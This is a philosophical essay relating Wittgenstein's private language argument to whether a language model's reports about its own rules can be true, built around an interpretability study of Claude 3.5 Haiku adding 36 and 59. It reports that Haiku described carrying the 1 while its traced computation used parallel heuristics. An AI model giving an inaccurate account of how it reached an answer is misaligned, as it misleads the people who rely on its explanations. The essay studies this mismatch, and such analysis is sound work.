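# Private language arguments and what makes an AI system's reports about its own rules true or false

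## What a language model claims when it says it applied a rule

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, often generate explanations of how they reached an answer. A model may correct a sentence and add that it applied a rule of grammar, or refuse a request and cite a policy. Anyone who relies on these systems has reason to ask whether such statements are true, which first requires knowing what would make them true. That is a question for the philosophy of language, where the best-known discussion of rules is Ludwig Wittgenstein's. It includes his private language argument, which holds that what seems right to a speaker cannot be the only standard for whether the speaker is right.

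*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a small example that raises the problem. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Asked to explain briefly how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1 and then added the tens (3+5+1=9), which is the method taught in schools. The researchers had also traced the computation that led to 95, and it looked quite different from the method the model described.

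A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a character. For each new token, the network passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position. The network then outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. The model therefore produced the "95" and the explanation of it in separate steps, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the later steps describe the earlier one. Because the request was for a one-word answer, the model had no room to write out intermediate results, so any adding happened inside the network before the answer appeared.

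### The circuit behind the sum

The tracing method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers from a much larger set of units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features. The researchers then draw an attribution graph of the features active on a given prompt, in which each edge shows how much one feature contributes to the activity of another, all the way to the output token.

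Addition suits the method unusually well because the domain is small. The researchers could run all 10,000 prompts that pair two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot which pairs activate a given feature. The plot completely describes what the feature responds to within that domain, so they did not have to guess from samples of text.

For 36+59, the graph splits into separate paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for the rough magnitude of the two numbers feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. Another path handles only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the paths support 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also identify a third path of intermediate precision, but Anthropic's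 *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for the general public, describes only two.

The step in the middle, where a feature stands for a combination of inputs such as "a 6 and a 9", works like an entry in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason for it. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Write p(a, b) for that total when the numbers are a and b. Because the total is a sum of separate contributions from a and b, plus a constant,

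p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4).

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each number and responds when the total is above zero. If it responds to every pair that makes 5, its totals for 1+4 and 2+3 are both positive. The totals for 1+3 and 2+4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must be positive too, and the feature also responds to a pair that doesn't make 5. No such feature can get from the separate numbers to their sum in one step. An intermediate stage has to register combinations of numbers, and the lookup features do this.

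Lindsey and colleagues note that many people also know the one-digit addition table by heart. Otherwise, the model's method has little in common with the one taught in school. Ameisen and colleagues found that almost none of the features represents the full answer until the very last layers, and they contrast the partial heuristics they saw with a "coherent procedural program". When Lindsey and colleagues traced the 95 in the exchange with the follow-up question, they found the same kinds of input, lookup and sum features as in the bare sum.

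### Testing the circuit by changing it

An attribution graph describes the second network, the one built to imitate Haiku, and is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. To test it, the researchers intervened on the model's internal state by setting groups of related features to the negative of their original values, then measured the effect on later features and on the answer.

Suppressing the feature for the final 6 disabled the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit but changing the last digit to the one 9+9 would give. Suppressing the feature for the final 9 gave 91, though by the same reasoning it should have given 92, since 6+6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the features for rough size disrupted the size path but left the last-digit path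 working. When they suppressed the lookup feature for 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about five.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested the lookup feature outside arithmetic prompts. They noticed that it was active in a citation to the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9 and the volume number ends in 6, so the year of publication ends in 5. When they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

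The altered answers to 36+59 would not by themselves rule out carrying, because a pupil who misread 36 as 39 would carry the 1 and also get 98. The stronger evidence is how the parts of the calculation depend on one another. In the school method, the tens column needs the 1 carried from the ones column. Without it, the pupil gets 3+5=8 and an answer in the eighties. In Haiku, the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact when the last-digit path was suppressed. The size path did not need a carry because it used the rough size of the whole numbers, including their ones digits.

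The researchers acknowledge limits to this evidence. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but make no claim about how common they are. The imitation network fails to capture part of Haiku's activity, which appears in the graphs as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The graphs also hold attention fixed, so they don't show why the network moved information from one place to another. The interventions are coarse because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. They also mislabelled some features, at one stage marking a "6 and 9" feature as "sum ends in 5".

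Even with these limits, there is good evidence that the size path and the last-digit path contributed to the 95. It is also plausible, given how those paths behaved under intervention, that nothing in the unmapped part of the computation amounted to carrying. But this is an inference with weaker support, because a partial map can miss other paths.

### The same sums in other models

Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure, less cleanly, in a small 18-layer research model. Outside Anthropic, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. They did not use an imitation network, which removes one of the main worries about the original study. Across 10,000 sums, they found neurons that matter for the last digit of the answer and others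 that matter for the tens digit. For each of the ten possible last digits, at least one neuron's contribution could be used to tell which of two sums had that digit, when only one did, at least 90% of the time. *ADAG* (2026), which describes a method for labelling circuits automatically, reports similar groupings in the same Llama model. For 18+24, one group of neurons was active for sums near 42 (and also near 140), and another for even sums.

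Researchers disagree more about how to describe the computation than about whether it uses several partial routes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) divides the work in Llama 3 8B among circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. This is closer to the column method taught in school, but having a separate circuit for each digit is not the same as carrying a 1 from one column to the next. Earlier work found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add by something like trigonometry, which doesn't involve a carried 1 either. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues concede that their tracing tools can make such a geometric structure look like a set of lookup entries. If that happened here, the lookup table is partly a product of the tools.

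All of this concerns how models add. Arora and colleagues, for instance, used prompts that called for the answer alone, so their results don't show whether Llama would describe its own method correctly. The Haiku exchange also may not be representative of newer models. In later tests of introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the models it tried, and it expects the ability to grow. A later model might give a better account of how it adds 36+59, or it might add differently. The exchange involved one model in one conversation, and it is useful here because there is a record of both what the model did and what it said it did.

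### Three claims in one reply

Haiku's reply, taken together with the answer it explains, involves at least three claims, and some of them can be true while others are false.

The *conformity claim* is the claim that an output is what a given rule requires, in this case that 95 is what addition requires for 36 and 59. It is true regardless of the circuit that produced the answer, because 95 would conform to the rule even if the network had guessed or memorised it.

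The *guidance claim* is that the output came about because of the rule, or by the steps the rule lays down. Haiku's reply makes a specific guidance claim, that adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens produced the 95. If the circuit account is right, this claim is false because nothing in the graph corresponds to the carried 1, although the model did do something with the 6 and the 9 that led to a final 5. A vaguer reply, such as "I added them", would have been much harder to fault, because using a set of cooperating heuristics that yields sums may count as adding.

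A rule can also guide someone whose answer doesn't conform to it. A pupil who works through the columns and carries correctly but slips on the last addition is following the school method, even though the answer is wrong.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch in Haiku to the model learning to explain sums and to calculate them in different ways. During training, it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, which describe carrying. It learned to calculate them without any instruction about the steps, as training adjusted the network until the answers came out right. In its public account, Anthropic says that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its own strategies. That wording suggests a lack of awareness, which goes further than the evidence that the stated and traced steps differ.

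A false guidance claim is informative only if such claims could have been true, and there is some reason to think they could. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) studies small networks of the same general type as a language model, trained only on arithmetic. In all 27 of the accurate models that could add, some of which could also subtract, an automated search found every sub-task that a column-by-column algorithm needs, in a workable order. A closer causal study of four models examined the carry. In one five-digit model, the researchers kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the activity of the others with averages. The model retained 94 per cent of its accuracy, whereas it retained none when they kept a random set of 48. A harsher version of the test lowered the figure to 62 per cent, so the 48 components do not fully account for the model's performance. Still,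 networks appear to be able to carry, which means that Haiku's reply described a possible process, though not the one it used.

The *identity claim* is that the model applied this rule and not another that agrees with it on every case so far. Haiku's reply presupposes that the rule was addition. Neither one correct sum nor 10,000 can establish this, because some functions match addition on all of those sums and differ from it on others. Examining the model's internals helps only partly. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model computes 57+39, but not directly how it computes x+y for any x and y. Ameisen and colleagues went beyond single prompts by studying the connections between features over the whole set of two-digit sums, but that set includes no addends above 99. The identity claim therefore remains open even for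 someone who accepts everything in the circuit study.

### What would make each claim true

A statement's *correctness condition* is what has to be the case for it to be true, which is distinct from the evidence anyone has for it. A calculator that displays 95 is evidence that 36+59 is 95, but the sum would still be 95 if every calculator were broken. Likewise, the interventions on Haiku are only evidence about the guidance claim. If a better tool revealed a carry in the part of the network that the graphs missed, the guidance claim would have been true all along, and the researchers' evidence would have been misleading.

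The correctness condition is also distinct from whatever caused the model to make the statement. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires an introspective report to be both accurate, meaning that it describes the internal state correctly, and grounded, meaning that a change in that state would change the report. A report can be accurate without being grounded. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Similarly, if one of the small networks that carry digits when adding could produce Haiku's sentence about 36+59, copied from a textbook, the sentence would be true by luck. The finding that Haiku learned its explanation from human writing is therefore a reason to doubt the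 explanation as testimony, but the explanation is false only if Haiku computed 95 in a different way from the one it describes.

Evidence can be strong or weak only if it is evidence of something, and the three claims differ in how clear that something is. For the guidance claim, the obvious candidate is the computation, though someone still has to say which pattern of activity in a network would count as carrying. The conformity claim seems to need only the output and the rule, but that leaves open what determines the correct answer for 36 and 59 under the rule. For the identity claim, it is unclear where to look at all, because the answers given so far fit more than one rule, and the steps inside the model may too. Beyond the output, what makes each claim true or false might be how the model would respond across all the cases it could ever meet, the computation inside it, or the public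 practice of adding, which gives words like "sum" and "carry" their use. Alternatively, a reply to "how did you get that?" might primarily give a reason for the answer rather than describe a process.

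## Wittgenstein's argument that a private standard is no standard

Wittgenstein's private language argument concerns a speaker whose only standard is what seems right. It comes from the *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after his death. The book consists of numbered remarks in which Wittgenstein argues with an unnamed opponent, often without marking who is speaking. He never laid the argument out in steps, and philosophers still disagree about its form. As Munz (2024) recounts in *Discussions of a Private Language*, Norman Malcolm took Wittgenstein to assume that there is a private language and deduce that it isn't a language. Peter Hacker finds several arguments in the remarks, and Barry Stroud denies that they contain a refutation. Any list of premises is a reconstruction, so the remarks themselves have to come first.

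### Thinking that one is following a rule

Shortly before he turns to private language, Wittgenstein discusses what it is to follow a rule. In §202 he remarks that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. A pupil may believe that she is adding by columns when she has forgotten to carry. She thinks she is following the method, and she isn't. Wittgenstein concludes that nobody can obey a rule "privately", because then thinking one was obeying it would be the same thing as obeying it. (The remark follows his discussion of a puzzle about how a rule can determine any action at all, which Saul Kripke later developed into a sceptical paradox.)

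Wittgenstein makes the same point with a stranger case in §237. A man treats a line as his rule. He runs one point of a pair of compasses along it while the other point draws a second line. He keeps changing the opening of the compasses, apparently with great precision, watching the first line all the time. Onlookers see no regularity in the changes and can't learn his way of following the line. Wittgenstein suggests we might say that the line seems to intimate to the man which way to go, but that it is not a rule. The man's attention and confidence don't make him right, because nothing he could draw would be wrong.

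### The diary of a sensation

In §243, Wittgenstein describes a private language as one whose words refer to what only the speaker can know, the speaker's immediate sensations, so that it is impossible for anyone else to understand it. A diary in cipher doesn't qualify, because someone could break the cipher. The same remark mentions people who speak only in monologue, but their language doesn't qualify either, since an explorer who watched and listened to them might manage to translate it. Ordinary words for sensations aren't private in this sense because of how children learn them. Adults teach a hurt child who cries to use exclamations and later sentences in place of crying, so "pain" is connected from the start with behaviour that other people can see.

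The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* finds this seemingly eccentric idea in much of modern philosophy. Descartes thought he could talk to himself about his experiences while doubting that anything existed outside them, so the meaning of his words could not depend on an outside world. Bertrand Russell said in lectures of 1918 that a logically perfect language would have a vocabulary largely private to one speaker, because a person needs only to be acquainted with a thing to understand its name. Jerry Fodor's later theory that people think in an inner code may also rely on the idea, though Fodor denied that Wittgenstein's argument applied to it. Sensations make the idea attractive. An itch seems to reveal what it is as soon as someone has it, so naming it seems enough to settle how to use the name from then on.

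In §258 Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary of a certain sensation by writing "S" in a calendar on every day that he has it. He can't define "S" in words, because then others could understand it. It seems that he can still give it an ostensive definition, which defines a word by pointing, as someone might teach "ochre" by pointing at a sample of paint. He can't point at a sensation with his finger, so he concentrates on it while he writes the sign, to impress the connection on himself. But that can only mean that he will remember the connection correctly in the future, and he writes that he has no "criterion of correctness" for this. One would like to say that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which for Wittgenstein only means that we can't talk about being right here.

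Wittgenstein uses "criterion" in a special sense. A criterion is something that counts as grounds for applying a word because of what the word means, whereas a symptom is something people have found by experience to accompany what the word describes. In §269, he notes that a person's behaviour supplies criteria for whether they understand a word, don't understand it, or only think they do.

Suppose the diarist writes "S" again a week later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two things he might mean. He might mean the sort of sensation he is having now. In that case, that sensation both gives the entry its meaning and makes it true, so the entry can't be false and is at best another definition. Wittgenstein's comparison in §279 fits this case. A man says he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it. Or the diarist might mean the sensation he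 named last week. Then the entry could be false, provided last week's ceremony gave "S" a meaning.

In §265, Wittgenstein considers whether a person can rely on memory to recover a private standard. A traveller who isn't sure when his train leaves may call to mind the page of the timetable. This image can confirm the time he first remembered because the image can itself be checked against the printed page. If he had no way to test the image, Wittgenstein says, it could not confirm anything. Relying on it would be like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. The copies agree whether or not the report is true, because the same press printed them all.

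In §270, Wittgenstein gives the sign "S" a use. The diarist discovers that whenever he has the sensation, a manometer (an instrument for measuring pressure) shows that his blood pressure has risen. From then on he can report a rise without the instrument. If he regularly misidentifies the sensation, it makes no difference as long as his blood pressure rises when he writes "S". Wittgenstein concludes that the supposed mistake is mere show. He compares supposing it to turning a knob that looks as if it controls a machine but is only an ornament.

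The manometer reading is a criterion for a rise in blood pressure, and the sensation is a symptom of one. "S" now has a standard, and the diarist fails to meet it if he writes "S" on a day when his blood pressure has stayed the same. But the standard comes from the blood pressure, which anyone with a manometer can measure.

### The argument in three premises

The remarks suggest the following argument.

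1. A sign says something only if a speaker can apply it correctly or incorrectly.
2. The difference between correct and incorrect needs a standard independent of the speaker's impression of being right.
3. In the private case, nothing but that impression is available.

So the private sign says nothing, truly or falsely.

The philosopher Brian Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, concludes that a shorter version of the argument fails. He accepts the thought behind premise 1, that "table" is a word and not a meaningless squiggle because some uses of it are clearly correct and others clearly incorrect. But he objects that "I have a headache" is meaningful even though a person who says it sincerely doesn't seem able to be mistaken. If that sentence can be meaningful without leaving room for error, perhaps "S" can too.

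One reply is that people also apply the word "headache" to others, and there they do make mistakes, as when an actor fools them. Garrett doubts that this helps with the first-person use. Wittgenstein goes further and denies, in §290, that a speaker who says he is in pain has identified his sensation by criteria. On his account, the speaker has learned to say it where he would once have cried. Philosophers call such a statement an avowal. The speaker doesn't infer it from evidence, and others normally take his word for it.

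An avowal can still go wrong, since the speaker may be lying or may not know what "headache" means, and his use of the word will show others whether he knows. The diarist can't use this account for "S", because he has cut the sign off from crying, groaning and everything else that lets other people teach and correct the word "pain". He also wants "S" to do more than a cry does, by recording whether he had the same sensation on Friday as on Tuesday, and such a record can be wrong. Premise 1 is therefore safe if it covers only signs that someone uses to record or describe, which is all the argument needs.

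Premise 2 has two readings. On the weaker one, something other than the speaker's impression has to make the application right or wrong. This is hard to deny, because if the impression made an entry right, every sincere entry would be right. On the stronger reading, someone has to be able to find out whether the application is right. This adds a requirement about evidence, so it doesn't follow from the weaker reading. Wittgenstein's phrase "criterion of correctness" doesn't settle which he meant, because a criterion is both something a speaker can go by and part of what a word means.

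### Does the argument depend on distrusting memory?

A. J. Ayer, who opened the public debate on private language with Rush Rhees in 1954, attacked the idea that the diarist is worse off than anyone else. He argued that all checking ends in some recognition that the checker simply trusts. The traveller who looks at a real timetable instead of relying on memory still has to recognise the figures on the page, and if he asks a clerk, he has to recognise the words he hears. According to Garrett, Ayer doubted whether even English has the kind of difference between being right and seeming right that Wittgenstein requires, because agreement about usage ultimately rests on what individual speakers remember and perceive. Coelho (2009) reports in *The Private Language Argument* that C. W. K. Mundle took up Ayer's point, reasoning that if everyone has to rely on memory alone at some stage, the diarist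 may rely on it to recognise his sensation.

According to Anthony Kenny, many philosophers had taken remembering the connection right to mean writing "S" only when one really has S. On that reading, the diarist's trouble is that his memory may be wrong and nobody can correct it. A good objection to this version of the argument is that a whole village may misremember too, so if the mere possibility of error made "S" meaningless, it would also make "oak" meaningless.

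Kenny replied that the diarist has to remember a meaning. He can misjudge whether today's sensation is S only if he knows what "S" means, and the argument is about whether he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees but says Kenny still left too much to memory. A worry that the diarist might forget what he had meant would again be about fallibility, and people know plenty of things that they could have got wrong. On the Encyclopedia's reading, the difficulty lies in the first entry, since even an inaccurate memory has to be of something that was definite before anyone remembered it. L. C. Holborow similarly replied to Mundle that concentrating on something inner fixes no criterion, so the diarist has nothing to remember or misremember.

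Suppose that Thursday's sensation is like Monday's in some ways and unlike it in others. Whether it is S again depends on which likenesses count, and concentrating harder on Monday would not have settled that. When someone names a pain in the ordinary way, the existing use of the word "pain" largely settles which likenesses count. Wittgenstein says in §257 that it shows the post where the new word is stationed. The diarist has no such help. He can't even explain that "S" stands for a *sensation*, because "sensation" belongs to the common language, and his use of it would need a justification that everybody understands.

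Rhees held that the sameness of two sensations comes from language. Mundle objected that people first notice that two sensations are alike and then give them the same name. He has a point, since animals tell food from other things without having a word for either, which suggests that a creature can be struck by some likenesses before it can speak. But a creature can be struck by a likeness without using a sign that it could get wrong. If the diarist writes "S" whenever a sensation strikes him as like Monday's, and nothing else bears on whether it is S, then for a sensation to be S is just for it to strike him that way.

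Ayer is right that checking comes to an end, and Wittgenstein agrees. He writes in §217 that once he has exhausted his justifications, he has reached bedrock and is inclined to say that this is simply what he does. The traveller at the station reads the timetable and trusts his eyes, but he may still be wrong, because the page may give 8.15 where he sees 8.45. The diary case has no equivalent of the printed time that could make the diarist wrong.

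In an example from Crispin Wright that Garrett uses, the diarist names many sensations and finds that S1, S2 and S3 always come in that order. One day he records S1 and then, immediately afterwards, S3. Since S2 has always come just before S3, he concludes that he misclassified the earlier sensation. He now has a use for the thought that a sensation seemed to be S1 but wasn't. Garrett thinks that this gives the diarist a working distinction between being right and seeming right, and that Wittgenstein went wrong by imagining a diarist with too few resources.

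The example does undermine the comparison with the newspapers, because these entries can contradict each other, unlike copies of one edition. Still, the diarist corrects one entry by relying on others and on a regularity he inferred from still others, so the correction works only if those entries already had a meaning. A defender could answer that the signs get their meaning together, from the whole pattern, much as the terms of a scientific theory may, and nothing in §258 rules this out. But the more the pattern supplies the standard, the less private the standard is. Anyone who read the calendar could notice that S3 had followed S1 and tell the diarist that he had made a mistake. As in the manometer example, he can be wrong because he has given "S" connections that another person could follow.

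### The charge of verificationism

Judith Jarvis Thomson attacked Malcolm's version of the argument. According to Coelho's summary, she thought it was neither important nor original, just the discredited principle of verification restated. Under that principle, a statement has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. If premise 2 depends on this principle, the only objection to the diary is that nobody can check its entries, and anyone who rejects the principle can ignore the argument.

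The charge of verificationism fits the stronger reading of premise 2. Garrett identifies the suspect step as the one where Wittgenstein, having given reasons to think that the diarist can't distinguish being right from seeming right for himself, concludes that there is no distinction. Garrett thinks this step barely counts as verificationist. It is easy to believe in truths about the external world that nobody will ever discover, but much stranger to suppose that a language contains distinctions of meaning that its own speakers necessarily can't draw. Supposing this would also be uncomfortable for a defender of private language, whose central claim is that the speaker understands it.

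A better answer gives up the stronger reading. Coelho, drawing on Kenny, points out that we can ask how to find out whether something is S only after somebody has fixed what being S is. The argument is about that earlier step. Kenny traces the demand for a standard to Wittgenstein's view, held long before the *Philosophical Investigations*, that a proposition must be capable of being false as well as true. A yardstick that grew or shrank to match whatever it was held against would not measure anything, even though its user could still read off the number. The trouble therefore has nothing to do with verification.

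Some evidence also suggests that Wittgenstein explicitly rejected the principle. Lytton Strachey wrote an imaginative description of Queen Victoria's dying thoughts, which nobody could hope to confirm. Peter Geach, who attended Wittgenstein's lectures of 1946–47, reported that Wittgenstein denied that being "unverifiable" makes such a description meaningless. On this view, it gets its meaning from its connection with the public practice of describing people's thoughts, as a chess move worked out on a scrap of paper gets its significance from the practice of playing chess. The students' notes from the same lectures, which Munz prints next to Geach's report, are less clear. In Geach's own notes, Wittgenstein says that the description has no use as it stands, and in another student's notes he asks what sense it could have if Strachey could not conceivably know. The evidence favours Geach's reading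 but doesn't put it beyond doubt.

This answer clears the argument of Thomson's charge but makes it depend on premise 3. If premise 2 no longer requires that anyone be able to check, the lack of a check can't show that there is no standard. Premise 3 therefore has to mean that private attention leaves the use of "S" unsettled, not just that nobody can tell how it was settled. Wittgenstein's remarks about naming support this stronger claim, but they amount to a view of what naming requires that someone who agrees with Russell about acquaintance will reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that a defender of private language would have to show that there was a correct way of using "S" independent of the diarist's later impressions. That is a fair demand, but a defender's failure to meet it would not prove that it can't be met.

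Garrett prefers a different argument, from John Cook. People think of sensations as private because they assume that two people can have similar headaches but never the same one. Cook compares this to saying that a son can't have the same build as his father, only a similar one. But a son whose build is exactly like his father's has the same build. If headaches are like builds in this respect, nobody has a headache that another person could not have, and a private language has nothing to be about. The argument may well succeed against private objects, but it leaves open whether a private standard would be a standard. Because it depends on what sensations are, it also doesn't extend to reports about anything else.

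### Whether other people have to apply the standard

A standard independent of the speaker's impression might or might not have to involve other people. The encyclopedia article *Private Language Problem* separates two theses that are easy to confuse. One is that nobody can use words that other people could not understand even in the right circumstances. The other is that a person who has always lived alone could not have a language, even if a visitor could have understood his sounds.

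Wittgenstein's wording gives some support to both sides of the question of whether language requires a community. He calls following a rule a practice and a custom, which suggests a community, but he also describes people who speak only in monologue and doesn't object to calling what they speak a language. The translations differ too. In the older English version of §265, to justify something is to appeal to "something independent". In the revised version printed beside the German in *Philosophische Untersuchungen*, it is to appeal to "an independent authority", which sounds more like a person. The German word, *Stelle*, can mean a place or an office, so it doesn't settle the question. Malcolm thought that language requires a community, while Gordon Baker and Hacker, who were at least as close readers, thought that it doesn't.

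Ayer imagined a Robinson Crusoe who reaches his island before he has learned any language and invents one to describe what he finds there, as Asaro (1994) explains in *A Case for Private Language*. Other people could learn this language, but none happen to be around. Few philosophers want to say that this is impossible, so an argument against private language would be hard to defend if it ruled this case out.

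The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the argument doesn't rule out Crusoe's language. Crusoe's world is independent of his impressions, and its facts can include connections between his signs and the things around him, which he can remember or forget. Garrett objects that Crusoe, like the diarist, has only his memory and senses to go on. Garrett thinks it begs the question to answer that a visitor could learn Crusoe's words and correct him, and that Crusoe must in any case owe his language to facts about himself and his world, whoever might have visited.

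Garrett's last point seems right, and it helps the argument more than it harms it. If Crusoe has a word for one kind of tree and in poor light applies it to another, he is wrong because of what the tree is and how he uses the word. A visitor could discover the mistake because Crusoe has already made it. The possibility of correction by others is then a sign that there is a standard, not what the standard consists in. This is the best way to understand Holborow's formula that the argument requires the possibility of a check, not an actual check each time.

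Holborow himself tried to allow for a partly private language. A speaker might use "headache" as everyone does but also distinguish two kinds of headache, by a difference he can't miss and can't convey to anyone. Holborow thought the speaker could still claim to tell them apart. Coelho objects that the original difficulty returns for the finer distinction, since nothing independent would bear on whether the speaker had drawn it correctly. Coelho suggests that the speaker might relate the difference to existing public words for other inner experiences, which would save the distinction only by making it describable.

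The three premises therefore support only the requirement that others *could* apply the standard, and only if whatever fixes it is open to them in principle. Showing that others must actually apply it requires the further premise that only a community's agreement can settle what counts as going on in the same way. Kripke's solution to his paradox depends on such a claim. *Privacy, Individuation, and Recognition* (Yang, 2001) also makes social practice central, treating it as the reality from which signs get their meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible compromise. Chess is essentially a game for two, yet a person can play against himself, so long as nobody takes solitary games as the standard case. Language might be essentially social in the same sense and still allow for a solitary speaker like Crusoe.

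### Reports that nothing could make true

Strachey's description of the queen's last thoughts will probably never be verified. If Geach's report is accurate, the description is still either correct or incorrect, because she either had such thoughts or didn't.

If the argument is sound, the diarist can't be wrong to write the second "S", or right even by luck, because nothing determines when "S" should be written. A scanner that recorded everything that happened in his brain on both occasions would not change this. The recordings would be alike in some respects and different in others, and someone would have to decide which respects mattered before anyone could use them to mark the second entry right or wrong. That decision would give "S" a new definition, which anyone with a scanner could apply, rather than reveal what the sign had meant all along.

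In §260 Wittgenstein asks whether the man who wrote "S" in the calendar made a note of nothing whatever. He answers that a note has a function, and this "S" so far has none. The same would be true of any report, by a person or an AI system, if nothing except its seeming right bore on whether it was right. If Claude 3.5 Haiku's statement that it carried the 1 were such a report, the circuit study could not have shown it to be false.

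## Whether a model's rules are private or only hidden

The private language argument would apply to a language model's statements about its rules if the third premise were true of them, that is, if nothing bore on whether a statement was right except its seeming right. The premise looks false for Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. Researchers found good reason to reject that account by examining the network, without relying on anything Haiku said about itself.

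### What other people can inspect

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. When the model runs, it also computes new numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. Anyone with access to the computers that hold these numbers can copy, read and change them. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, changed a model's predicted year for a journal from 1995 to 1998 by swapping one lookup feature for another.

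Something is *hidden* if others don't know it but could in principle find it out. It is *private* in the strict sense only if no one but the speaker could possibly know or check it. Many companies keep their models' weights secret, but the weights are only hidden, like a diary written in cipher. Outsiders could read the weights if the company released them.

Researchers can have all of a model's numbers without understanding them. Lindsey and colleagues could record any activation in Haiku, and most of their graphs still didn't give them satisfying insight. Better tools may change that, but no tool would help with the diarist's "S", because nothing settled what "S" meant.

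Haiku's explanation doesn't have that problem, since it used words that already had a meaning. Schools taught children to carry long before anyone built a language model, so researchers looking for a carried 1 know roughly what to look for. That would not be so if a model made up the word "quell" for whatever it had just done with the 6 and the 9, and connected the word with nothing else. Researchers might find a feature that was active whenever the model produced "quell" and decide to use the word for that feature, but they would then be giving it a meaning, much as "S" got one from the manometer. So access to the network is not enough to make a report true or false, because the report's words must also have a use that doesn't depend on the report itself.

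Haiku also differs from the diarist, who, according to defenders of private language, knows his sensation better than anyone else could. Haiku had no such advantage over the researchers, who knew more about how it reached 95 than its explanation contained. Carrying a digit is a step in a calculation, not a sensation. Someone might object that a model could also have sensations, and that these would be private if anyone's are, but whether it has them is a separate question.

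### Fodor's dilemma

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor defended inner codes against Wittgenstein, arguing that people think in an inner language they never learned. Alexander sets out the reasoning in *Reid's Theory of Language* (2010). To learn a word, a child has to learn a rule for what the word applies to. Fodor thought the only available account of this learning is that she forms a hypothesis about the rule and tests it. But she needs some language to represent the hypothesis in, and a child learning her first language doesn't yet have a public one, so she must already have an inner one.

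Candiotto (2013) explains in *A hipótese da linguagem do pensamento de Jerry Fodor* that Fodor took the idea from computers. Programmers can install many languages on a computer, but its processor directly executes only machine language, which consists of patterns of bits. Fodor supposed that people similarly think in an underlying language, which he and others called mentalese, and use languages like Portuguese to communicate. Philosophers in Wittgenstein's tradition had treated thinking and communicating as inseparable roles of a single public language.

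An English speaker's words match her beliefs because she knows the conventions of English and keeps to them. Nobody adopts mentalese, the inner code Fodor proposed, by convention. He therefore took the private language argument as a challenge to show what else could connect such a code with what the thinker believes, and he answered that causal laws could. It is a convention of English that a speaker believes that a thing is red if and only if she assents to "it is red". For mentalese, Fodor replaced assent with a computational relation between the organism and a formula of the inner code, and convention with natural law. Given how the nervous system is built, the organism has the belief if and only if it stands in that relation to the formula.

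*Does Artificial Intelligence Use Private Language?* (Miller 2021) presents Fodor's defence as a dilemma about the word "private". If the word covers only what nobody else could know, it doesn't apply to mentalese, because people can find out about inner states by means other than introspection. If it covers any code that works without public conventions, it also applies to a computer's machine language. Computers plainly use such codes, so an argument that private languages in this second sense are impossible must be wrong.

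There are good reasons to accept the narrow half of the dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the words of Wittgenstein's private language stand only for the speaker's immediate sensations, while words of mentalese can stand for dogs, cities or quarks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* adds that Fodor accused Wittgenstein's followers of confusing belief in inner states with belief in a mental substance separate from the body. He also denied that knowing other people's mental states requires a logical connection between those states and behaviour. Behaviour could then be a symptom of them in Wittgenstein's sense, a sign that people learn from experience to rely on. This seems right for the lookup features in Haiku, though a Wittgensteinian will dispute it for pain. Researchers discovered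 the features by experiment, and the definition of "lookup feature" need not mention anything Haiku says.

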